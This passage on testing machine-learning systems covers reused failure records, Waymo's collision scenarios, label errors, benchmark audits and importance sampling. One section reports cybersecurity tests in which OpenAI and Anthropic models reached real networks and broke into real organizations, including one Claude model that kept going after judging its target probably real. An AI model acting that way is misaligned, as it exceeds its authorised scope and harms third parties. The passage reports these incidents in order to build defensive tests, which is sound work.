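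A tester can also use the results of several models at once. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted which tasks a new model would fail from the failures of the model most similar to it. Given a failed task and a passed one, it ranked the failed task as riskier 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the other models. A related method did no better than chance for one older model with few recorded results.

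Vision models vary just as much in how often another model's failures fool them. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), image changes that had fooled one of the robot's vision models fooled another between 0.8% and 29.8% of the time, depending mostly on the second model. A carmaker should therefore test its own detector on a sample of a rival's failures before spending much on collecting more.

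### What incident records contain

Researchers can rerun another model's failures because they have the exact inputs, but testers who learn of a failure from a newspaper or a public database usually don't have them.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued that AI companies repeated each other's mistakes because they had no shared record of them, while aviation had long recorded its failures. It introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, which held more than 750 incidents by 2024. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concluded that some uncertainty about the causes, harm and technical details of incidents was unavoidable.

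The main reason is that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both draw on news articles. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), their records lack activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, also depends on what people publish or volunteer.

| Source | What a record can provide | What a tester often still needs |
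|---|---|---|
| AI incident databases | News accounts of what happened | Inputs, logs, model version and cause |
| Police crash databases | The type of collision and the road users involved | Exact movements before the crash |
| Studies that record everyday driving | Video and sensor data from crashes and near-crashes | What another car's sensors would have detected |
| Medical-device recalls | The maker's account of the fault | The conditions that triggered it |

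The shortage of detail about medical devices is why Wallace and Kuhn could use only about a third of the recalls they examined.

Combining databases is also difficult. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, and found only six compatible fields. One database had no field for the country affected, and the other had less detail about who was harmed.

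Official investigations are much more useful. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) gives the example of the first pedestrian killed by an autonomous vehicle. Because regulators treated the death as a transport accident, they published reports with significant technical details. Most incidents in the database lack such details.

### From an incident to a test case

A tester who lacks the original input has to construct a new one, in five steps.

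1. *Event.* Write down what happened, without guessing why.
2. *Mechanism.* Find out why it happened, and note which parts of the explanation are uncertain.
3. *Precondition.* Work out what had to be true for the failure to occur.
4. *Counterpart.* Look for places where the same thing is true, or could become true, in one's own system.
5. *Test case.* Create that situation safely and decide what the system should do.

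Two AI companies disclosed incidents in July 2026 that show how the steps work. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing machine-learning models. The event was a break-in at a real company during a test, and the mechanism involved a previously unknown software vulnerability. The precondition, which was broader, was that a model told to attack a simulated target had some route to real ones.

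Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures in its own tests. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Hamit's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic found three incidents, dating back to April and involving three models and six runs. In each incident, a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

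The mechanism was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error at an outside testing company had left the connection open. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither company had known about the error. A search for the precondition found all three incidents, which a search for OpenAI's particular vulnerability would probably have missed. Random sampling would probably have missed them too, because they involved only six of 141,006 runs, and a check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

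Other developers can derive at least two tests from these incidents. The first checks the test environment by trying to reach an outside address before each run and cancelling the run if the attempt succeeds. The second checks the model. Testers tell the model that everything it can reach is simulated, then place it in a sealed environment with increasingly clear signs that its target is real. The model passes if it stops and reports the problem.

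The second test is worth running because the three Claude models behaved differently. One continued after recognising that its target was probably real, in some cases reasoning that the company must still be part of the exercise. Another stopped once it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the models' goals or values. The false instructions support that description, but they don't fully explain why one model stopped and another continued.

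The same precondition can occur in applications outside cybersecurity. A company might tell an AI agent that it is cleaning up a copy of a customer database when the agent is connected to the original. A tester can build a replica of the original, include recent orders that wouldn't appear in an old copy, and check whether the agent asks before deleting anything.

Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, and promised closer monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on outside partners' systems.

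### Waymo's tests from human crashes

Waymo has borrowed failures from human drivers on a much larger scale. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company tests whether its cars can avoid a collision when someone else does something surprising, such as running a red light. People will keep making these mistakes around driverless cars, so records of human crashes are a reasonable guide to what the cars will encounter.

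Testers start by listing combinations of road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features, and remove those that can't produce a conflict. They compare the list with national crash databases to confirm that it covers every known type of crash. Those databases contain little information about the seconds before impact and omit some collisions, so the testers add video from studies of everyday driving, dashcam recordings and data from Waymo's cars. These sources also supply realistic speeds and accelerations.

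Test drivers then act out many of the conflicts on a closed track while a car records them, with mannequins replacing people where the risk is too great. Waymo replays the recordings in a simulator, where it can change speeds and positions to make a collision more likely. It simulates some situations entirely, such as those involving light rail.

Before offering driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Many came from its earlier service in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. To find missing scenarios, testers compared driving data from those suburbs and San Francisco. Large groups of pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the testers added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd. They also added a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

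Waymo decides whether its system passes by comparing it with a simulated human driver who is always sober and watching the conflict. No real driver is this attentive all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this reference driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when responding to someone else's mistake. It also has an unfair advantage, because the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever works best. Waymo concentrates on scenarios that the reference driver sometimes fails, since those it always passes or always fails can't be used to tell good driving from bad.

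Waymo's software had to do at least as well as the reference driver at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries. It had to meet this standard for vehicles as a whole, for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, and in 35 smaller groups of scenarios, so that good results in one couldn't hide bad results in another. Kusano and colleagues report that it met the criteria, but they don't publish the scores. An earlier company account, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), describes the scenarios and metrics as proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

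The researchers published a check of what the scenarios had missed, reviewing 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over while the car was responding to someone else's action. The existing scenarios didn't cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. The collection was large and drew on crash records, earlier tests and systematic lists, but Waymo found these gaps only by driving.

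The tests also leave out conflicts that the car starts, such as driving past a stopped school bus, and failures of its sensors. Human crash records are a poor source for sensor failures because people don't have lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, so the records can't show how a car behaves when its lidar stops working.

### When borrowed failures mislead

A borrowed failure can look relevant when its cause doesn't exist in the system under test. Suppose a rival's detector missed a man in a dark coat because its camera lost detail in the dark. A carmaker whose cars also use heat-sensing cameras might recreate the scene, see its detector find the man, and conclude that the rival's problem doesn't affect it. But heat-sensing cameras may have a similar problem on a summer evening, when the road is as warm as a person's body. The carmaker would find that case only by working from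 the cause of the rival's failure, which public records often omit.

The causes of human crashes have the same limitation. A driver who hit a cyclist while reading a message failed for a reason that doesn't apply to a detector, and the scene may be easy for the detector. Waymo's method partly avoids this by borrowing the cyclist's surprising move rather than the driver's mistake.

Public records also mostly contain failures that somebody noticed and considered newsworthy. Suppose reporters cover nine in ten crashes in which a driverless car injures someone, but only one in 100 near misses. A database with 9 injury crashes and 10 near misses would then represent 10 injury crashes and 1,000 near misses. A tester can use such a database to find kinds of failure, but not to estimate how common each kind is. Some serious failures never appear in public records. Two of the organizations that Claude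 broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

Borrowed failures also go out of date. In Khairy and colleagues' study, at least 80% of the weaker assistants' failures didn't recur on GPT-5.2-chat. If a failure has been public for years, developers may have trained newer models on it, so a model's pass may show only that the answer was in its training data.

The carmaker can check whether borrowed cases are still useful by comparing their failure rate with the 1% rate in its random test. If its detector misses 30 people in 300 borrowed images, those images reveal failures ten times as often as random ones. If it misses only three, the rate is the same as in the random test, and the carmaker would do better to turn to newer failures or to models more like its own.

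## Whether a constructed case is valid and has a right answer

If the detector misses 30 people in 300 borrowed images, the carmaker has to check how many of those misses are the detector's fault. Some of the images may show scenes that couldn't happen, or scenes the detector was never meant to handle. Others may have the wrong label.

| Problem with the case | Example | What a miss means |
|---|---|---|
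| It cannot occur | An editing program has pasted in a child whose feet hang half a metre above the road | Little, since no street looks like this |
| It lies outside the operating conditions | A skier on a mountain slope | The detector has a limit there, but it still meets its specification |
| Its answer is wrong | The label says "pedestrian", but the figure is printed on an advertising poster | The detector was right |
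| Its answer is disputed | Someone sits on a parked scooter at the kerb | It depends on how the carmaker defines a pedestrian |

The tester should compare each case with the written operating conditions before running the detector, because a tester who checks only after a miss will be tempted to rule the case invalid.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels the model uses. A photograph of a car is invalid for a model that classifies animals, although the model will still label it as an animal. The floating child is valid by this definition because anyone can see that it's a child. Riccio and Tonella treat realism separately, so a tester who cares about real streets has to check both validity and realism.

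One study tested five programs that generate images to make classifiers fail, and asked 220 people to judge the results. Automatic checkers accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. These checkers use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the checker rejects any image with a large rebuilding error. This method screens edge cases poorly because they are unfamiliar by design, and the checkers had trouble with images that differed from the original data but that people still recognised. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports better results from combining several such measures and learning from human judgements.

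### Impossible scenes that can still reach the model

Testers leave impossible combinations out of a covering array, but a faulty camera can still send the detector images that no real street scene would produce. Half the frame may be black, or a loose cable may make the camera repeat one frame for several seconds. Typing errors can also produce impossible values, such as a temperature of 986 instead of 98.6.

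Such an input is worth testing if it can reach the model, but the right answer is different. If half of a frame is black, the detector can't find a pedestrian there, so the car should report a camera fault and slow down. Fault logs and repair records are a good source of these cases, and a better one than random changes to individual pixels. Riccio and Tonella point out that such changes hardly occur in use unless the camera malfunctions, and consider them more relevant to security testing.

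Data-entry errors are hardest to catch when they produce possible values. If a nurse enters a 70-kilogram patient's weight in pounds, the record shows 154 kilograms, which some patients weigh. A range limit won't catch this error, but a comparison with yesterday's weight would.

### Where the right answer comes from

Software testers call the source of a case's correct answer an *oracle*. Random held-out test data usually comes with labels, but when testers construct a new case, they also have to find an oracle for it.

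Testers usually rely on expert judgement to decide the right answer. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in KITTI, a standard collection of driving images. They asked whether each object was a real human and what the person was doing, rather than relying on the question "is this a pedestrian?" Eleven people answered each question, and the researchers sent cases with high disagreement to 11 more. Even 11 answers can leave a lot of doubt. If six are "yes", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such annotators who would say yes runs from about 28% to 79%. If opinion stays evenly split after more answers, the tester shouldn't count either output as a failure.

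Simulators and physical or logical constraints can supply part of an answer. A simulator records where it placed each child, so nobody has to draw a box, but it also records a child who is completely hidden behind a van. Real datasets contain the same fault. *AutoVDC* (2025) found 39 wrong annotations in KITTI test data, some of them for objects hidden from the camera. In video at 30 frames a second, even a fast runner moves only about 30 centimetres between frames, so a detector that finds someone in the first and third frames but not the second has almost certainly made a mistake.

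For computer code, the oracle is often a set of tests, which language models can now write. In *TestPrism*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) evaluated such tests on 300 programming tasks, each with five correct programs and five faulty ones. The usual standard is that tests reject the unrepaired program and accept the reference solution. Tests from the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met this standard on 60% of the tasks, but they also judged all the other programs correctly on only 28% of the tasks. Of the 286 failures the researchers analysed from six models, half came from faulty checks and about a third from behaviour that the tests didn't cover.

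Some of those errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because Li and colleagues decided which programs were correct by running existing test suites, though two experts had screened the suites. Even so, the tester should try an oracle on several different correct answers and several wrong ones before using it.

### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer to a case, but the tester knows how it should relate to the answer for another case. Such a link is called a *metamorphic relation*. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a change $T$, two common forms are

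$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(T(x)) \ge f(x)$$

CheckList uses the equation for tests that change a city name and the inequality for tests that add an insult. The equation also applies to a street image made slightly brighter, and the inequality to a patient's predicted risk of death, which shouldn't fall when one vital sign worsens and the others stay the same.

If the detector finds a pedestrian in the original image but not in the brighter copy, the tester can tell without a label that one output is wrong. If it misses the pedestrian in both, the relation holds and the test passes. A model that gives every patient a 5% risk of death also satisfies both relations. The tester therefore also needs some cases with known answers, or a stricter relation that requires the risk to rise by some minimum amount.

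The relation itself can be wrong. Mirroring an image leaves a pedestrian a pedestrian but turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow. The generators that Riccio and Tonella studied start from an image with a known label and assume that small changes won't alter the label, which wasn't always true.

A rule that risk only rises as a measurement increases can fail when the relationship reverses. Some vital signs are dangerous when too high or too low, so the tester has to state the rule in terms of distance from the healthy range. Similarly, more light makes a pedestrian easier to see until it causes glare.

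The other comes from treatment. A model trained on hospital records learns how often patients died after doctors had treated them. Suppose doctors treat very high fevers at once but wait before treating moderate ones. Deaths may then be less common among patients with very high fevers, and a model that predicts this is accurate but breaks the rule. The prediction is right for forecasting deaths under the hospital's present care, but using it to decide who needs treatment could be fatal, because the risk is low only if the treatment continues. The tester therefore has to know what the prediction is for before choosing the relation.

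### Why wrong labels collect among failures

A small share of wrong labels can make a set of collected failures unreliable. Suppose a test has 10,000 cases, each with two possible answers. 2% of the labels are wrong, and the model is truly wrong on 4% of cases, independently of the labels.

1. The model is wrong on 400 cases. In 392 of them the label is right, so the tester sees a failure.
2. In the other 8, the model and the label are both wrong. With only two answers they must agree, so the tester sees a pass.
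3. The model is right on 9,600 cases, but 192 of these have wrong labels, so the tester sees a failure in each.

The tester collects 584 apparent failures, and 192 of them, or 33%, are label errors. In general, if the model's true failure rate is $r$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, label errors make up

$$\frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + r(1-e)}$$

of the apparent failures. The better the model, the larger this share becomes.

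| True failure rate | Label errors among apparent failures, if 2% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 4% | 33% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

Keeping only the cases that two models both fail can increase the share of failures caused by label errors. If each model is wrong on 4% of cases and their errors are unrelated, label errors account for 92% of the failures they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, close to what Hossain and colleagues found among leading language models, the share is 48%. Testers who use cases that other models failed should therefore check the labels before concluding that a case is hard for models in general.

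The labels may also be wrong on the same cases as the model, since a child who is hard for the detector to pick out is also hard for a person to see. Suppose half of the 200 wrong labels fall on cases that the model gets wrong. The tester then sees 400 failures, of which 100 are label errors. That is a smaller share, but the other 100 wrong labels make real failures look like passes.

Label errors may exceed two per cent in street images. Penquitt and colleagues estimated that KITTI's original labels missed or misplaced 18% of pedestrians, or 49% if the count includes tiny figures and people in regions that KITTI's makers had deliberately left unlabelled.

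The effect shows up in false alarms as well. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled images from KITTI and three other datasets, then looked at objects that a detector had reported but the original labels lacked. Among the reports in which the detector was most confident, 57% on KITTI and 28–38% on the other datasets turned out to be errors in the labels. (The KITTI figure again includes the regions left unlabelled on purpose.)

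The new labels left the ranking of detectors largely unchanged on most datasets, but not on KITTI. With KITTI's original labels, RT-DETR-L scored 78.5 out of 100 and Grounding DINO scored 29.2. With the new labels, RT-DETR-L scored 27.3 and Grounding DINO scored 39.4. The researchers suggest that detectors trained on KITTI had become biased towards its original labels.

### Audits of three benchmarks

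Benchmarks for language models have had similar problems. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software bug and runs hidden tests on its repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of at least 82 of them (59.4%).

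In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that were not in the description. One set of tests imported a function by name, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behaviour. For example, one set of tests covered three mathematical bugs when the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, and if none of them is flawed, the rate for the whole set is 16.4%. But OpenAI had already screened every problem in the set when building it in 2024, by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidates.

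Passing a broken case can also be evidence that a model saw the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned the parameter. OpenAI concluded that the models it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

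OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too weak and would let an incomplete repair pass, a flaw that works in the models' favour.

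Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true figure could be higher. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post by someone who audited the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks can't be solved. That count leaves out tasks whose tests are too weak, so it may not conflict with OpenAI's.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had wrong answers even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the new version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Unlike the 59.4%, this rate covers the whole benchmark, so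 it doesn't depend on how often models failed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old version had therefore probably marked many correct answers wrong.

### Whether artificial cases predict real failures

A simulated child with a perfect label is useful only if the detector responds to it roughly as it would to a real one. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how well various models label every pixel of a street scene in real bad weather and in clear images with artificial effects added. Across the models, the average score on 15 artificial effects correlated at 0.76 with the score on real conditions. They consider this strong support for artificial tests.

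The results for single conditions are much less reassuring.

| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A carmaker worried about near darkness would learn little by changing the brightness of daytime images. The correlations between artificial and real conditions also indicate only which models do better than others, so a model could fail twice as often in real snow as in artificial snow without affecting them.

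*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared four models that look for debris on roads in drone images. All four scored lower and raised more false alarms on synthetic images than on real ones, but they ranked in the same order. The best model came first every time the researchers resampled the images, while the full order matched in only 71% of small synthetic samples. Such a test can help a buyer choose the best of several detectors, but it can't measure how often that detector will fail on real images.

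Images from generative models need more caution. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreated photographs of big cats and bears with several image generators. A network could easily distinguish the copies from the originals, even though many looked photorealistic. Error on the copies still roughly indicated whether error on real photographs would be high or low.

Test results on generated cases can stop indicating how a model will handle real ones if developers train and test with the same generator. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a network trained on images from the Qwen generator recognised 98% of new Qwen images but only 10% of real ones. A network trained on real photographs recognised 73% of the real ones. If the carmaker trained its detector on images of children from one simulator, it should test on images of real children, or at least on images from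 another simulator.

The carmaker can also check its simulator directly by rebuilding 40 real scenes in which the detector missed someone and 40 in which it found everyone. If the detector misses someone in 30 of the rebuilt failures and 3 of the rebuilt passes, the simulator reproduces much of what makes a scene hard for the detector. If it misses someone in 30 of the failures and 28 of the passes, a miss in the simulator is almost no evidence that the detector would miss someone on the road.

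### What it costs to review cases

Penquitt and colleagues recorded how long people needed to decide whether a box contained a pedestrian. Asking 11 people one question took 38 seconds per box in total, while the full procedure, with about 48 answers per box, took 125 seconds. These times exclude drawing the boxes. The shorter review was of low quality and introduced more errors than it removed.

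Reviewing the 100 apparent misses in the carmaker's random test would take about three and a half hours at 125 seconds each, and reviewing all 10,000 images would take nearly 350 hours. Specialist work takes far more effort to review. OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems required at least 828 separate reviews by experienced engineers.

AI can do part of this work, as it did in the SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath audits, but reviewers should form their own opinion before they see the AI's suggestion. When Penquitt and colleagues showed annotators a proposed label for kitchen objects, average support for that label was about 17 percentage points higher than when they showed none. They found little or no such bias for KITTI's street scenes.

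The tester should review a random sample of passes as well as the failures. Wrong labels are concentrated among the failures, but reviewing only those can make a detector look better than it is, because the reviewers remove unfair failures and never see passes that a wrong label caused. Using detectors to find suspicious labels has the same weakness. In the KITTI study, this missed up to 66% of the label errors, mainly because the detectors hadn't reported anything where the errors were. If a sample of 300 passes contains no wrong label, the rate of wrong labels among all passes is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. Reviewing that sample takes a little over ten hours.

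## What a score on a curated set means

Suppose the carmaker tests the detector on 200 images from each of the five groups in the earlier table, and has checked that every image is realistic and correctly labeled.

| Factors at an extreme | Share of use | Misses in 200 images | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1 | 29.16% | 2 | 0.29% |
| 2 | 4.86% | 10 | 0.24% |
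| 3 | 0.36% | 60 | 0.11% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 120 | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 193 in 1,000 (19.3%) | 0.98% |

The detector fails on 19.3% of the set, but its failure rate in use is still 0.98%. The 19.3% figure depends on the mix of images the tester chose. With 400 four-extreme images instead of 200, the same detector would fail on 26.1% of the set.

### Getting back to a failure rate in use

To estimate the rate in use, the tester multiplies the failure rate measured in each stratum by that stratum's share of use, and adds up the results:

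$$\hat{R} = \sum_s w_s \hat{r}_s$$

The last column of the table does this. The result, called a *stratified estimate*, is right on average if the tester knows the shares and draws the cases at random within each stratum.

An error in a group's share of use can change the estimate as much as new test results would. If three-extreme images make up 1% of use instead of 0.36%, and the other groups shrink in proportion, the same 1,000 results give an overall rate of 1.16%.

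Random sampling within each stratum is harder to arrange for a curated set. If all 200 three-extreme images come from one badly lit street, the measured 30% applies only to that street. The formula can't be applied at all to a collection of past failures, however large. Suppose the carmaker has 60 recordings of pedestrians whom the detector missed. The detector fails on all 60 because only failures were collected. It may have met 200 similar pedestrians or 20,000, and nobody counted the ones it found. Reported failures also make up an unknown share of use. The tester can use the recordings to define a stratum, such as people in dark coats in near darkness, then estimate how common such people are and test the detector on a fresh random sample of them.

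Even with correct weights, a test set built to find failures may give a poor estimate of the overall failure rate. The next table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 images.

| Plan | Images with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 extremes | Raw failure rate | Typical error in the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 656, 292, 49, 4 and 0 | 0.98% | 0.31 points |
| Equal groups | 200 each | 19.3% | 0.39 points |
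| Neyman allocation | 528, 331, 121, 19 and 1 | 1.8% | 0.28 points |

Equal groups do worse than a random sample because they contain too few ordinary images, which make up most of real use. *Neyman allocation* gives each stratum a number of cases proportional to $w_s\sqrt{r_s(1-r_s)}$, so a stratum gets more cases if it is common or if its results vary a lot. This gives the smallest error in the overall rate for a fixed number of cases, but it is a poor plan for studying rare groups. With only 19 three-extreme images, the tester would know that group's failure rate only to within about 10 points, compared with 3 points for 200 images.

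Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, so testers have to guess them, perhaps from an earlier version of the model. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) estimated the variation in each stratum from models' predictions. Neyman allocation substantially improved the estimates on some tasks but did worse than the baseline on others, where sampling each stratum in proportion to its share was more accurate.

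### Weighting single cases

*Importance sampling* makes the same correction case by case. If case $x_i$ comes up in use with probability $p(x_i)$ and the tester draws it with probability $q(x_i)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

In the equal-groups plan, each group makes up 20% of the test. A miss in a three-extreme image counts as 0.0036/0.2, or 0.018, of a failure, and a miss in an all-ordinary image counts as 3.3 failures. With these weights, the 193 misses add up to about 9.8 failures in 1,000 images, again 0.98%.

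*A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the condition for this estimate to be right on average. Every case that can occur and can fail must have some chance of being drawn. A test made only of extremes breaks that condition because it can't include the pedestrians with umbrellas whom a model misses in otherwise ordinary images.

Meeting the condition may not be enough in practice. Suppose one kind of failure happens in 1 of every 10,000 random cases, but the tester's method produces it only once in a million draws. A test of 10,000 cases then has a 1% chance of including it. The other 99% of such tests leave it out of the estimate. When it turns up, it counts as 100 failures, and the estimated rate for it is 100 times too high. A carmaker usually runs only one test, so it can't rely on these errors cancelling out over many.

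### Choosing which cases to label

Importance sampling is also useful when inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive. A hospital may have 10,000 scans and only enough money for specialists to examine 200. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for choosing which inputs to label.

1. Train a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict the right answers.
2. For each unlabelled input, use the surrogate to estimate how wrong the tested model is likely to be.
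3. Draw an input at random, giving a higher chance to those with a larger expected error, and have somebody label it.
4. Record the tested model's error on that input, with a weight that corrects for the way it was chosen.
5. Update the surrogate if the budget allows, and repeat from step 2.

With a pool of $N$ inputs and a budget of $M$ labels, the weight for the $m$th input is

$$v_m = 1 + c_m\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right), \qquad c_m = \frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

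where $q_m$ is the probability with which the tester drew it, and $u_m$ is the probability it would have had if all the remaining inputs were equally likely. If the two are equal, the weight is 1, as in an ordinary average. Inputs that the tester was more likely to draw get a smaller weight. Without the weights, the method overestimates the model's error, because it seeks out hard cases.

In experiments with image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. The result depended on the surrogate. When they used one network's own uncertainty to choose its test cases, the estimates were worse than with random sampling, because a network often assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes. A *random forest*, a much simpler model made of decision trees, worked better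 as a surrogate for that network. They suggest that a surrogate can succeed simply because it differs from the tested model, since its predictions then differ from some of that model's confident errors.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never updated it, and it could be a tenth of the size of the tested model. On tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, this typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The method did badly on one combination of models and data, which they traced to many wrong labels. They also devised a way to estimate the estimation error from a single run, but their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% of the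 time.

The weights caused more trouble when models wrote free text. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that straightforward versions of the method did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The surrogate often scored a question as easy when the tested model's uncertainty was high. The method rarely sampled these questions and gave them very large weights, so a few of them dominated the estimate.

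They returned to stratified sampling. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and the method sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then approximates Neyman allocation, draws questions at random within each group and weights the groups by size. The estimate is right on average however badly the smaller model sorts the questions, as long as every group contributes at least one question. This reduced the number of labels needed by 23% on average. That is far less than the early results on images suggested, but even a poor smaller model can't produce enormous weights. The benchmark questions all had definite answers. The estimate describes performance on the whole pool of questions, so it won't reflect real use if the pool doesn't.

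### Dangerous drivers in simulation

Researchers at the University of Michigan have used importance sampling to measure how often an automated car crashes. Most driving in ordinary simulated traffic is uneventful. If the simulated drivers always behave dangerously, the car crashes often, but its crash rate does not measure how often it would crash on real roads.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, combined the two kinds of traffic. They used recordings of real highway drivers to calculate how often drivers in a given situation choose each of 33 manoeuvres, such as braking at a certain rate or changing lane. Simulated drivers normally choose manoeuvres with the same frequencies, but at selected moments the simulator makes one driver more likely to do something dangerous.

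To choose the moment, the simulator multiplies two numbers for each possible manoeuvre. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which uses a later version of the method, describes them as how often human drivers make the manoeuvre and how likely it is to cause a crash. Suppose drivers in a certain position cut in front of the car once in 10,000 opportunities, and the simulator raises this to one in ten. If the car then crashes, the crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

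The simulator changes as little as possible because the weights multiply. If it alters 100 independent choices, and each one raises the average squared weight by 10%, together they raise it by a factor of about 14,000. A handful of runs would then determine the estimate. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain that this is why earlier methods could handle only short scenes with a few road users. Feng and colleagues could alter so little because most serious crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes with one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries.

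In simulated highway driving, the method measured the crash rates of two automated drivers as accurately as ordinary traffic did, in a test several orders of magnitude shorter. The group published a further version in *Nature* in 2023. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) says the researchers trained the simulated drivers only on the moments that matter for safety, discarding the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected. They then drove real cars among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, one urban and one highway. According to the university, this reduced the test miles needed by 99.99%. At that rate, 30,000 miles would replace 300 million ordinary ones.

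The saving depends on knowing in advance which situations are dangerous. The simulator estimates this from a surrogate, usually a model of a human driver, but an automated car may crash where a human wouldn't. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) point out that the simulator rarely produces crashes its surrogate doesn't predict. The test may therefore underestimate the crash rate, just as a sample can miss a failure that comes up once in a million draws. Their group, which includes Feng, uses several surrogates at once and adjusts the mix as results come in, which helps with crashes that at least one surrogate predicts.

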